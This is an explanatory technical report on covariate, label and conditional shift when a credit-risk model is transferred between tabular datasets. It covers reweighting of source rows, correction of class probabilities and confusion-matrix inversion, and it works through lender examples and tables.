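# Covariate, conditional and label shift when a model is transferred between tabular datasets

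## Three ways the data can change between two tables

A tabular dataset holds one case per row and one measurement per column, such as loan applicants with their incomes and job histories, or patients with their test results. Organisations often train a predictive model on one table and then use it on another, usually because the second has too few known outcomes to train a separate model. The rows of the second table rarely come from the same population as those of the first. Dataset shift is any difference between two tables in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and its effect on a transferred model depends on which part of that distribution differs.

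Suppose lender A has trained a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default. Lender B wants to use A's model because it opened recently and few of its loans have reached the end of their term. Lender A's table is the source, with rows drawn from a distribution P, and lender B's is the target, with rows drawn from a distribution Q. In both tables, x is an applicant's inputs and y is the outcome, either default or repayment.

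The columns of the two tables seldom match completely. Both lenders may record income and job status (shared columns), while only A buys a credit-bureau score (a source-only column) and only B records rent payments (a target-only column). Jocteur, Maume-Deschamps and Ribereau (2026), in *Transfer learning for causal forests*, reserve "domain adaptation" for tables with the same features and use "transfer learning" for tables whose features may differ. Most methods assume the easier case of matching features, according to *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* (2026). The definitions of shift also need the same x in both tables, so x here means the shared columns. Leaving a column out of x can turn one kind of shift into another.

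### Two factorisations, three definitions

Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

The first reading starts with the distribution of applicants' characteristics, P(x), and then gives the risk of default for applicants with those characteristics, P(y|x). The second starts with the shares of defaulters and repayers, P(y), and then gives the distribution of characteristics within each group, P(x|y).

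In covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for every x that can occur in both tables. In label shift, the class shares change, so Q(y) differs from P(y), but Q(x|y) = P(x|y). In conditional shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so Q(y|x) differs from P(y|x) for at least some x, whether or not the mix of applicants also changes. A fourth term, class-conditional shift, covers a change in P(x|y).

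Which factorisation suits a problem depends largely on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) base their taxonomy on this distinction in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. In card fraud, the user's behaviour determines the class, so they write the problem as P(x)P(y|x) and define covariate shift only for such problems. They write medical diagnosis as P(y)P(x|y), because the disease produces the symptoms, and define label shift only for problems of this second kind.

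Amos Storkey makes a similar argument in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits, so a model of risk given habits remains valid after the ban. When the outcome comes first in the causal order, however, an outside change to y alters P(y|x) and invalidates a model of it, even if that model fits the source data well.

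Real cases can be harder to classify. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as its example of covariate shift. As pay goes up across the economy, an old model that scores people by income slowly fails. This happens because a given salary no longer indicates the same financial security, which is a change in P(y|x). If only the mix of incomes had changed, the risk at each income would be the same and the model's estimates would remain correct. The paper's example of a change in P(y|x), a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, fits its category better.

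### One default rate, three causes

Suppose job status is the only input. At lender A, 70% of applicants have stable jobs. These applicants default at 9% and the rest at 40%, so the overall default rate is 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 40% = 18.3%. At lender B, only 30% of applicants have stable jobs, but each group defaults at the same rate as at lender A. The overall rate is therefore 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 40% = 30.7%. This is covariate shift. The overall default rate is about two thirds higher at lender B only because fewer of its applicants have stable jobs.

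Label shift and conditional shift can each produce the same 30.7%. The table sets the three versions of lender B beside the source.

| | Stable share of applicants | Default rate, stable jobs | Default rate, unstable jobs | Overall default rate | Stable share of defaulters | Stable share of repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 70% | 9% | 40% | 18.3% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| Lender B, covariate shift | 30% | 9% | 40% | 30.7% | 8.8% | 39.4% |
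| Lender B, label shift | 64.6% | 16.4% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| Lender B, conditional shift | 70% | 25% | 44% | 30.7% | 57.0% | 75.8% |

In the label-shift row, defaulters and repayers each look exactly as they did at lender A, but there are more defaulters. This could arise even if B served the same kind of people as A, if its archive had kept every defaulted loan and only about half of the repaid ones. Storkey discusses this practice as imbalanced data. Analysts discard rows from the common class to save computation, which creates a label shift of known size. In the conditional-shift row, the applicants are the same as before, but a stable job reduces their risk of default much less than it did, as might happen in a recession that affected the large employers.

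A changed default rate therefore does not establish label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating class shares, divides covariate shift into a "pure" kind, in which P(y) stays the same, and a "mixed" kind, in which P(y) changes along with the inputs, as in the lender example.

In the table, covariate shift also changed the make-up of the defaulters, and label shift also changed the default rate within each job group. These changes were unavoidable because equating the two factorisations of P(x, y) gives P(x)/P(y) = P(x|y)/P(y|x). If both conditional distributions stayed fixed, this ratio would stay fixed for every pair of x and y, and because probabilities sum to one, P(x) and P(y) would stay fixed too. So as long as every kind of applicant sometimes defaults and sometimes repays, a real change can be covariate shift or label shift but never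 both, and an analyst who assumes one rules out the other.

### Where the names came from, and where they mislead

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Statisticians had long known the problem as selection bias or incomplete data. In the final chapter of the 2009 collection, Shimodaira recalls Shun-ichi Amari asking at a workshop why it had that name, and concludes that the name had failed to indicate the context as intended. The collection also introduced the term "dataset shift". In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues counted six other labels for the same general idea, including "fracture points" and "changing environments". They also found a published definition of covariate shift in which P(y|x) changes, although under the usual definition it stays the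 same.

The terminology is still not standard. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) records two synonyms for label shift, "prior probability shift" and "global drift". Many writers call a change in P(y|x) "concept shift" or "concept drift", Jocteur and colleagues call it "model shift", and *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026) calls it "posterior shift". These synonyms are harmless once the reader knows them, but two other habits cause mistakes.

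The term "conditional shift" is ambiguous because it can refer to a change in either P(x|y) or P(y|x). *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed, and calls label shift "target shift". Li, Song and colleagues (2026) follow that usage in *TAFFY*, where they generate shifted tables to pretrain a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many tables and then predicts on a new one. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, mean a change in P(y|x), which is the sense defined above. A shift can fit the first sense but not the second. In the "pure" covariate shift of *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, P(x|y) changes while P(y) and P(y|x) stay the same. This is conditional shift under Li and colleagues' definition, although a correct model of default risk would remain correct.

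The second habit is to use "label shift" for any change in P(y). Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) do this in the main text of *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* and admit in a footnote that it is a slight abuse of the term. Under this loose definition, all three versions of lender B are label shift. An analyst who then applied a label-shift correction to the covariate-shift version would raise every applicant's estimated risk, even though the original estimates of 9% and 40% were right.

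Moreno-Torres and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues also disagree about how often these shifts occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(x) to stay fixed when P(y|x) changes. They set aside cases in which both change as rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Gardner and colleagues hold that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three kinds. This second view is more plausible for two lenders, which are unlikely to differ only in their applicants, so this report defines conditional shift without any condition on P(x). Covariate shift and label shift are then best understood as assumptions that an analyst makes to justify a particular correction.

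### Models and measures

Many of the models transferred between tables are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits the rows by simple questions (is income above some figure? is the job stable?) and predicts an average for each group. Boosting builds a long series of small trees, fits each one to the errors remaining after the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations. Gardner and colleagues used them as baselines, alongside a plain neural network, because boosted trees were still the best available method for many tables.

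The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of rows it labels correctly. The shift gap is the difference between a model's performance on target data and its performance on source data held out from training. In Gardner and colleagues' test on home-equity loans, the source and target applicants differed in a third party's estimate of their risk, and the tuned trees were 22.6 percentage points less accurate on the target applicants.

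Accuracy alone may not show which shift has occurred. Suppose lender A's model uses only job status and correctly estimates default rates of 9% and 40% for the two groups. Both rates are below one half, so the model predicts that every applicant will repay and is right 81.7% of the time. At lender B, it is right 69.3% of the time, whichever of the three shifts has occurred.

Two other measures, ROC-AUC and calibration, help separate the cases. ROC-AUC (or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the estimated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the applicants given a 40% risk default. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into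 bins and averages the gap between the predicted and observed rates. Comparing the mean prediction with the overall default rate is enough for a rough check.

| Lender A's model, used at | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Mean predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 81.7% | 0.72 | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Lender B, covariate shift | 69.3% | 0.65 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Lender B, label shift | 69.3% | 0.72 | 20.0% | 30.7% |
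| Lender B, conditional shift | 69.3% | 0.59 | 18.3% | 30.7% |

Under covariate shift, the ranking score falls even though every probability is still exact, because most of B's applicants are now in the unstable group and the model cannot distinguish between them. Under label shift, the ranking score stays the same because it depends only on how the model's scores are distributed among defaulters and among repayers, and neither distribution has changed. The probabilities, however, are now far too low. A lender that set interest rates from them would lose money, while one that used the model only to rank applicants would notice no change.

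Something close to label shift occurs in real lending data. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 134,804 loans that the online platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models' ranking of loans by risk held up, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. Shifting every prediction by the same constant on the log-odds scale, chosen so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate, removed most of the error.

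This change could be label shift, but Shoeibi and colleagues rightly avoid calling it that because the public data cannot identify the cause. A downturn that multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would be a conditional shift, yet it would produce much the same pattern in the data. The researchers' correction also needed the 2016 outcomes, which a lender in B's position does not yet have.

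Lender B has the applications from the first day, so an analyst can use them to train a domain classifier. The analyst pools the rows of both tables and trains a model to predict from the inputs which table each row came from. Credit-scoring researchers call this adversarial validation. If the classifier does better than chance on rows it has not seen, the inputs differ between the tables. With job status as the only input, it would reach a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on the covariate-shift version of lender B and 0.53 on the label-shift version. It would score exactly 0.50 on the conditional-shift version, because the applicants there are the same as lender A's and only their chances of repaying have changed.

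## Covariate shift and the reweighting of source rows

In the covariate-shift version of lender B, lender A's model still predicted the right risk for every applicant, because it estimated a separate default rate for each job group. Most models are less flexible. A linear model, for example, assumes that risk changes by the same amount with each step of income, and the best-fitting line depends on which incomes are common in the training table.

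### How a model fails while P(y|x) stays the same

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outcome. Training then trades off errors across the inputs, giving more weight to those with more rows. Suppose income comes in three bands, and an analyst at lender A fits a straight line to the default rates by least squares. Most of lender A's applicants have high incomes, and most of lender B's have low ones.

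| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| True default rate at both lenders | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of A's applicants | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of B's applicants | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Best line for A's applicants | 32.0% | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| Best line for B's applicants | 38.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% |

The line fitted to A understates the risk of low earners by eight points. This adds little to the overall error at A, where low earners are a tenth of applicants, but they are the majority at B. The line's root-mean-square error is 4.0 points at A and 6.9 at B. The best line for B has an error of 4.0 points there, because its large mistake is on high earners, who are rare at B.

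Even a model of the right form gives poor estimates where the source has few rows. If A has 1,000 finished loans, 700 of them to people with stable jobs, the standard error of the estimated default rate is about 1.1 points for the stable group and 2.8 points for the unstable group. Most applicants at B are in the unstable group, where the estimate is less certain.

The worst case is a region with no source rows. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) point out in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that lenders usually know about defaults only among the customers they accepted. If A refused everyone with an income below 20,000, its table has no outcomes for such people, and if B lends to them, A's model has to extrapolate. A linear model continues its slope, so if it predicts a 25% risk at 20,000 and five points more for every 10,000 less, it will predict 30% at 10,000. A decision tree gives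 everyone below its lowest split the same average, and a boosted sum of trees is flat there too. A's table has no data to show which prediction is closer to the truth.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compared a mild and a severe case of covariate shift on US census records, using random forests to predict whether a person had a job. In the severe case, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right for 66% of the general population, and adding people of all ages to the training data raised this to 73%. In the mild case, young people were overrepresented in the training data, and reweighting the existing rows raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

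Covariate shift does not change the best predictor when the model is correctly specified and the source covers the target's support. Tian (2024) proves this in *Lecture 3* for models trained on log-likelihood. At each value of x, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true P(y|x), however common that x is. The same predictor therefore minimises the average loss over any mix of inputs, although the mix still affects how precisely that predictor can be estimated from a finite table.

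### Making source rows count as target rows

When the model is misspecified, an analyst would like to minimise its average loss on B's applicants, but has no outcomes for them. Importance weighting expresses that loss as an average over A's rows. Write ℓ for the loss on one row:

E_Q[ℓ] = Σₓ q(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) ℓ

= Σₓ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · Σᵧ P(y|x) ℓ

= E_P[w(x) ℓ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The second line multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0. It also replaces Q(y|x) with P(y|x), which the covariate-shift assumption allows. If the relation between x and y has changed, perhaps because the shared columns omit something important, the weighted loss is the loss for a nonexistent population that combines B's applicants with A's risks.

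In the job-status example, the weight is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for applicants with stable jobs and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the rest. The weighted default rate among A's loans is 0.7 × 0.43 × 9% + 0.3 × 2.33 × 40% = 30.7%. This matches B's true rate without using any outcomes from B. In the income example, refitting the line to A's rows with weights of 6, 1 and 1/6 gives the best line for B.

With one or two coarse columns, an analyst can find the weights by counting. With many columns, the obvious method is to estimate the two densities and divide one by the other, but density estimation is hard and this tends to work poorly, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. A domain classifier avoids the problem. Let α be the target's share of the pooled rows, and let π(x) be the probability that a pooled row with inputs x came from the target. Cai and colleagues write this probability,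 by Bayes' rule, as

π(x) = α q(x) / [α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)]

and solving for the ratio gives

w(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)) × (1 − α)/α

The last factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose A supplies 9,000 rows and B 1,000, so α is 0.1. The pool then holds 6,300 stable applicants from A and 300 from B, so the odds that a stable applicant came from B are 300/6,300 = 0.048. Multiplying by 0.9/0.1 = 9 gives a weight of 0.43, as before. For unstable applicants the odds are 700/2,700 = 0.26, and the weight is again 2.33. Omitting this factor makes every weight nine times too small. The same model still minimizes a plain weighted loss, but a fixed cap on the weights or a fixed penalty on model complexity has a different effect.

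The formula requires calibrated probabilities, so a classifier that ranks rows well but is overconfident will produce bad weights. The classifier should also score only rows it was not trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorise which table each training row came from.

Kernel mean matching, which Huang, Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2006, finds the weights directly, without density estimates or a classifier. The analyst solves for non-negative weights, up to some limit, that bring the weighted averages of the source rows as close as possible to the plain averages of the target rows. A kernel, which measures the similarity between two rows, extends the matching from column averages to the averages of a large family of functions of the columns, so spreads and correlations match as well. With job status as the only column, matching the share of stable jobs is enough, and the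 weights are again 0.43 and 2.33.

The same approach can estimate an average outcome, such as B's default rate. Another option is to fit a regression to the source and average its predictions over the target's inputs. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Yu and Szepesvári that the regression method generally converges more slowly than kernel mean matching.

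### What weighting costs in sample size

An average in which a few rows carry most of the weight is less precise than one in which all rows count equally. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted rows that would give about the same precision. For n source rows with weights that average one, it is n/E_P[w²]. In the job-status example,

E_P[w²] = 0.7 × 0.43² + 0.3 × 2.33² = 1.76

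so the effective sample is 1/1.76, or about 57%, of the rows. A's 1,000 loans are worth about 570 when they stand in for B's applicants.

Cortes and colleagues show that the same quantity governs how far a weighted estimate can be from the truth. (In their notation, P is the target and Q the source.) Take a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, and let M be the largest weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

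target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

For large n the last term dominates, and it depends on the data only through the effective sample size. With 1,000 loans and 95% confidence, the margin is 7.9 points without shift and 10.7 points under the lender's weights. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with the variance of the weights, E_P[w²] − 1, so the loss of precision is not due to a loose proof. Both results assume that the weights are known exactly, and estimating them adds further error.

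In the lender example the weights have an upper limit because job status takes only two values. For continuous columns the ratio is likely to be unbounded, and its variance can be infinite (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025). Cortes and colleagues show that for normal distributions, the variance of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In their simulations, a weighted classifier learned quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training rows. A narrow source has few rows from the outer parts of a wide target, and those rows get enormous weights and largely determine the model.

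Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee for unbounded weights with a finite second moment, but the margin shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for unbounded ratios.

### Columns that give the table away

The weights must account for every difference in x, including differences unrelated to the outcome. Suppose 60% of B's applicants live in one postcode area that supplies only 2% of A's, and that postcode is unrelated to both job status and default. Including postcode in the weighting multiplies the weights of A's applicants from that area by 0.60/0.02 = 30 and those of everyone else by 0.40/0.98 = 0.41. This does not improve the model, and it reduces the effective sample from 57% of A's 10,000 loans to about 3%, or from 5,700 loans to about 310.

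A site code is worse because it can separate the tables by itself. If A's branches have codes 1 to 50 and B's have codes 51 to 60, no source row could have come from B, so every true weight is zero. A trained domain classifier will give these rows probabilities near zero of coming from B, and rescaling the resulting weights to average one mostly magnifies the classifier's noise. When the probability is near one, small errors in it become large errors in the weight. With tables of equal size, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999.

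The simple remedy is to leave such columns out of both models. This is safe only if the outcome does not depend on them once the other columns are fixed. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) automate the choice. They use the source labels to learn a short numerical summary of each row that keeps what predicts the outcome, then estimate the weights from the summary alone. The rate at which their error bounds shrink with more data depends on the length of the summary instead of the number of columns. For a fairly smooth relation (a smoothness index of 2), halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data with 20 columns but only about 11 times as much with a three-number summary.

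Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on six synthetic and real datasets, and this method had the highest mean accuracy. Its guarantee depends on the summary keeping all the predictive information in x. If a learned summary loses some of it, P(y|summary) may differ between the tables even when P(y|x) does not.

### Weaker weights

Analysts often accept some bias to get steadier estimates. They can clip the weights at a maximum, or flatten them by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the shift, and setting it to 1 corrects for it fully. The table shows both methods applied to A's loans, with the weights rescaled to average one.

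| Weights on A's loans | Share of total weight on stable jobs | Estimated default rate at B | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 70% | 18.3% | 100% |
| Flattened (λ = 0.5) | 50% | 24.5% | 84% |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 40% | 27.6% | 70% |
| Full (λ = 1) | 30% | 30.7% | 57% |

Clipping is common but does not always help. In the easier of two simulations by Cortes and colleagues, capping the weights had no effect until the cap reached the largest 1%, and then it reduced accuracy. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. Grouping rows by weight and giving each group its average weight worked better, and the classifier needed fewer rows to learn than it did with full weights.

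The analyst still has to choose λ. Cross-validation, the usual method, trains the model on some of the source rows and scores it on the rest, so the scores measure performance on the source. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by w(x). By the identity above, this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target loss for any model and loss function.

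They tested weighted cross-validation by fitting a straight line to a curve, with 150 training rows centred at 1 and test rows centred at 2. Full weighting reduces the effective sample to about 10 rows, so the choice of λ matters a great deal. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 with λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with λ chosen by the weighted version. Choosing λ using the test outcomes would have given 0.069. A more recent proposal, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), argues that picking one λ ignores the uncertainty about how much to correct, and instead averages models with different degrees of correction.

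### When unweighted training is enough

Shimodaira's original analysis, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with unlimited data, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model, but equal weights are best for a correctly specified one. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

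Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthen the second half of this result. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, and logistic regression is a standard example. Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is correctly specified, unweighted maximum likelihood on the source alone is within a constant factor of the best that any method can do in the worst case. The proof needs no upper limit on the density ratio. The excess loss on the target is of order

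Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a source row and a target row reveal about the parameters. For the model with one default rate per job group, the trace is 0.43 + 2.33 = 2.76, compared with 2 when there is no shift. The shift therefore raises the excess loss by 38%. Weighting cannot recover any of this, because all rows in a job group have the same weight and the estimated rates do not move.

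In linear regression with d standard normal inputs, shifting their mean by a vector a raises the trace from d to d + |a|². With ten columns, a shift of three standard deviations in one of them raises the trace from 10 to 19, which nearly doubles the excess loss. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues agree that unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer and that weighted training converges to the right one if the weights are bounded.

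How much this matters in practice depends on how often models are correctly specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correctly specified. But their survey of earlier work includes a proof by Ma and colleagues that plain maximum likelihood is suboptimal for a broad class of kernel models, so flexibility alone does not guarantee that it is optimal. For these kernel models, penalised fitting is optimal when the density ratio is bounded, and penalised fitting with truncated weights is optimal when the ratio may be unbounded but has a finite second moment.

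Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) object in *When Shift Happens* that real problems are rarely well specified, because hidden causes of both inputs and outcome differ between populations. But such a difference usually changes P(y|x), and weights based on x cannot correct for that. Their objection is therefore a stronger argument against assuming covariate shift than for weighting.

### Weights in large neural networks

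Reweighting can also lose its effect when a network is large enough to fit every training row. Weights matter when a model must misclassify some rows, because they determine which mistakes add most to the loss. A network that classifies every training row correctly has no mistakes to trade off. For linear models trained by gradient descent on classes that a line can separate, earlier theory had shown that the boundary settles where its distance to the nearest points is greatest, which depends on where the points are and not on their weights.

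Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave the same way. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, this effect disappeared for most weight ratios. The effect also disappeared in a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, compared with the typical three or four.

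L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing rows from one class did change the predictions, so subsampling may substitute for weighting when the table is large. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theory of why the effect of weighting fades.

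*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale and found that the effect had disappeared after about 230 passes. Vo also tried to test covariate shift by changing the mix of cats and dogs within an "animal" class and of cars and trucks within a "vehicle" class. Weighting made no difference, but every version of the model was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about weighting.

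Byrd and Lipton ran these experiments on images and text, and weighted examples by class, not by q(x)/p(x). In a table with coarse columns, applicants with identical inputs often have different outcomes, so no model can fit every row and the weights still affect the fit. With many continuous columns, a large network can memorise even noisy outcomes. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had little effect after they flipped 5% of the training labels. A small number of shallow boosted trees usually leaves some training errors, so the weights should still affect the fit.

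## Label shift and the correction of class probabilities

Label shift, unlike covariate shift, makes even a perfect model of the source wrong at the target. P(y|x) depends on how common each outcome is, so if defaults become more common while P(x|y) stays the same, the risk of default rises at every x. The error is simple enough that an analyst who knows the new class shares can remove it without retraining the model.

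### The correction formula

Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities in each table:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

The second line uses p(x|y) in place of q(x|y) because label shift makes them equal. Dividing the second line by the first gives

q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] · p(y|x) · [p(x)/q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class. The analyst can therefore drop it, multiply each predicted probability by its class weight q(y)/p(y), and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

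q(y|x) ∝ [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) applied the formula, which was already well known, to case-control studies. These studies may recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on the resulting table gives probabilities suited to a population in which half the people are sick, and the formula adjusts them for a clinic where the disease is rarer.

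Suppose the default rate is 18.3% at lender A and 40% at lender B, but the distribution of features among defaulters is the same at both lenders, as is the distribution among repayers. The weight on default is 0.400/0.183 = 2.19, and the weight on repayment is 0.600/0.817 = 0.734. An applicant with a stable job has a 9% risk of default at lender A. Multiplying the class probabilities by their weights gives 2.19 × 0.09 = 0.197 for default and 0.734 × 0.91 = 0.668 for repayment, so the corrected risk is 0.197/(0.197 + 0.668), or 23%. For an applicant with an unstable job, the same correction raises the risk from 40% to 66%.

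With two classes, the correction multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same number, here 2.19/0.734 = 2.98. On the log-odds scale, it adds a constant, 1.09. The adjustment that removed most of the error on the 2016 LendingClub loans added a constant to the log-odds in this way.

### What label shift breaks

The table compares lender A's model at both lenders. Accuracy is for predicting default when the estimated risk exceeds 50%. Precision (the share of flagged applicants who default) and recall (the share of defaulters who are flagged) are for a fixed rule that flags every applicant with an unstable job.

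| | Lender A | Lender B, uncorrected | Lender B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted default rate | 18.3% | 21.2% | 40.0% |
| Actual default rate | 18.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Precision of the fixed rule | 40% | 66% | 66% |
| Recall of the fixed rule | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% |

The uncorrected model still predicts that everyone will repay, although 40% of applicants do not. The correction raises the estimated risk for unstable applicants above 50%, so the model now predicts that they will default. The uncorrected model also leads to wrong decisions at other cut-offs. If lender B refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 20%, it will accept stable applicants because the uncorrected model puts their risk at 9%, but 23% of them will default.

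Recall is measured within one class, so label shift does not change it. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use this to derive a lower bound on accuracy. A fixed rule's accuracy is the average of its recalls weighted by class shares, so it cannot fall below the lowest recall, however the shares change. The fixed rule recognises 65.6% of defaulters and 78.0% of repayers, so its accuracy will be at least 65.6%.

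Pure label shift leaves the population ROC-AUC of a fixed two-class model unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the model's scores within each class. The correction cannot change it either, because multiplying all the odds by the same number preserves the ranking. With three or more classes, the usual one-vs-rest AUC can change, because "the rest" mixes the other classes in proportion to their shares.

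Once lender B has some outcomes to measure the AUC with, a fall beyond sampling noise therefore points to another kind of shift. With 100 finished loans and a 40% default rate, the standard error of the AUC in this example is about 0.046, so a measured value of 0.65 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 loans it is 0.015, and the same value would be strong evidence against pure label shift. A steady AUC is weaker evidence for pure label shift, because a downturn that multiplied every applicant's odds of default by 2.98 would lower the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.70.

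*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) proves that a change in the mix of patients preserves a medical model's ranking when the outcome causes the features, as in most diagnosis. It also proves that such a change preserves the model's calibration when the features cause the outcome, as in much prognosis. Lending looks more like prognosis, so label shift is most plausible there when the outcome affects which rows enter the table, as in the archive that discards repaid loans.

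### Inverting the confusion matrix

The formula needs q(y), and lender B has no outcomes yet. It does know how often the model flags its applicants. At lender A, the rule "unstable means default" flags 65.6% of defaulters and 22.0% of repayers, and label shift leaves both rates unchanged. If π is B's default rate, then

flagged share = 65.6% × π + 22.0% × (1 − π)

If the rule flags 39.4% of B's applicants, π = (39.4 − 22.0)/(65.6 − 22.0), which is 40%.

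Epidemiologists used this approach in the 1960s to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended its theory to modern classifiers with any number of classes and called it black-box shift estimation. They use held-out source rows to build a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of these rows with predicted class i and true class j. They also record μ, the share of target rows that the model assigns to each class, and solve C w = μ for the class weights w = q(y)/p(y).

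The method requires that P(x|y) be the same in both tables, that every class in the target occur in the source, and that C be invertible. The model need not be accurate or calibrated. Lender A's model with a 50% threshold fails the last condition because it never predicts default, so one row of C is all zeros. Using average predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions solves this. At A, the model's average predicted probability of default is 29.3% for defaulters and 15.8% for repayers. At B the overall average is 21.2%, so the estimated default rate is again (21.2 − 15.8)/(29.3 − 15.8) = 40%.

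Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

for n held-out source rows, m target rows and k classes. Here σ is the smallest singular value of C, which approaches zero when the model can barely tell some classes apart. In the lender example, the flagged share among 1,000 applicants has a standard error of 1.5 points. Dividing by the gap between the two flagging rates, 0.436, turns this into 3.5 points on the default rate. If the rule flagged 30% of defaulters and 22% of repayers, the gap would be only 0.08 and the standard error about 17 points.

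More data does not help when the shift is of another kind. The table applies the same inversion to several versions of lender B.

| What changed at lender B | Share flagged | Estimated default rate | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 39.4% | 40% | 40% |
| Covariate shift, 70% unstable jobs | 70% | 110% | 30.7% |
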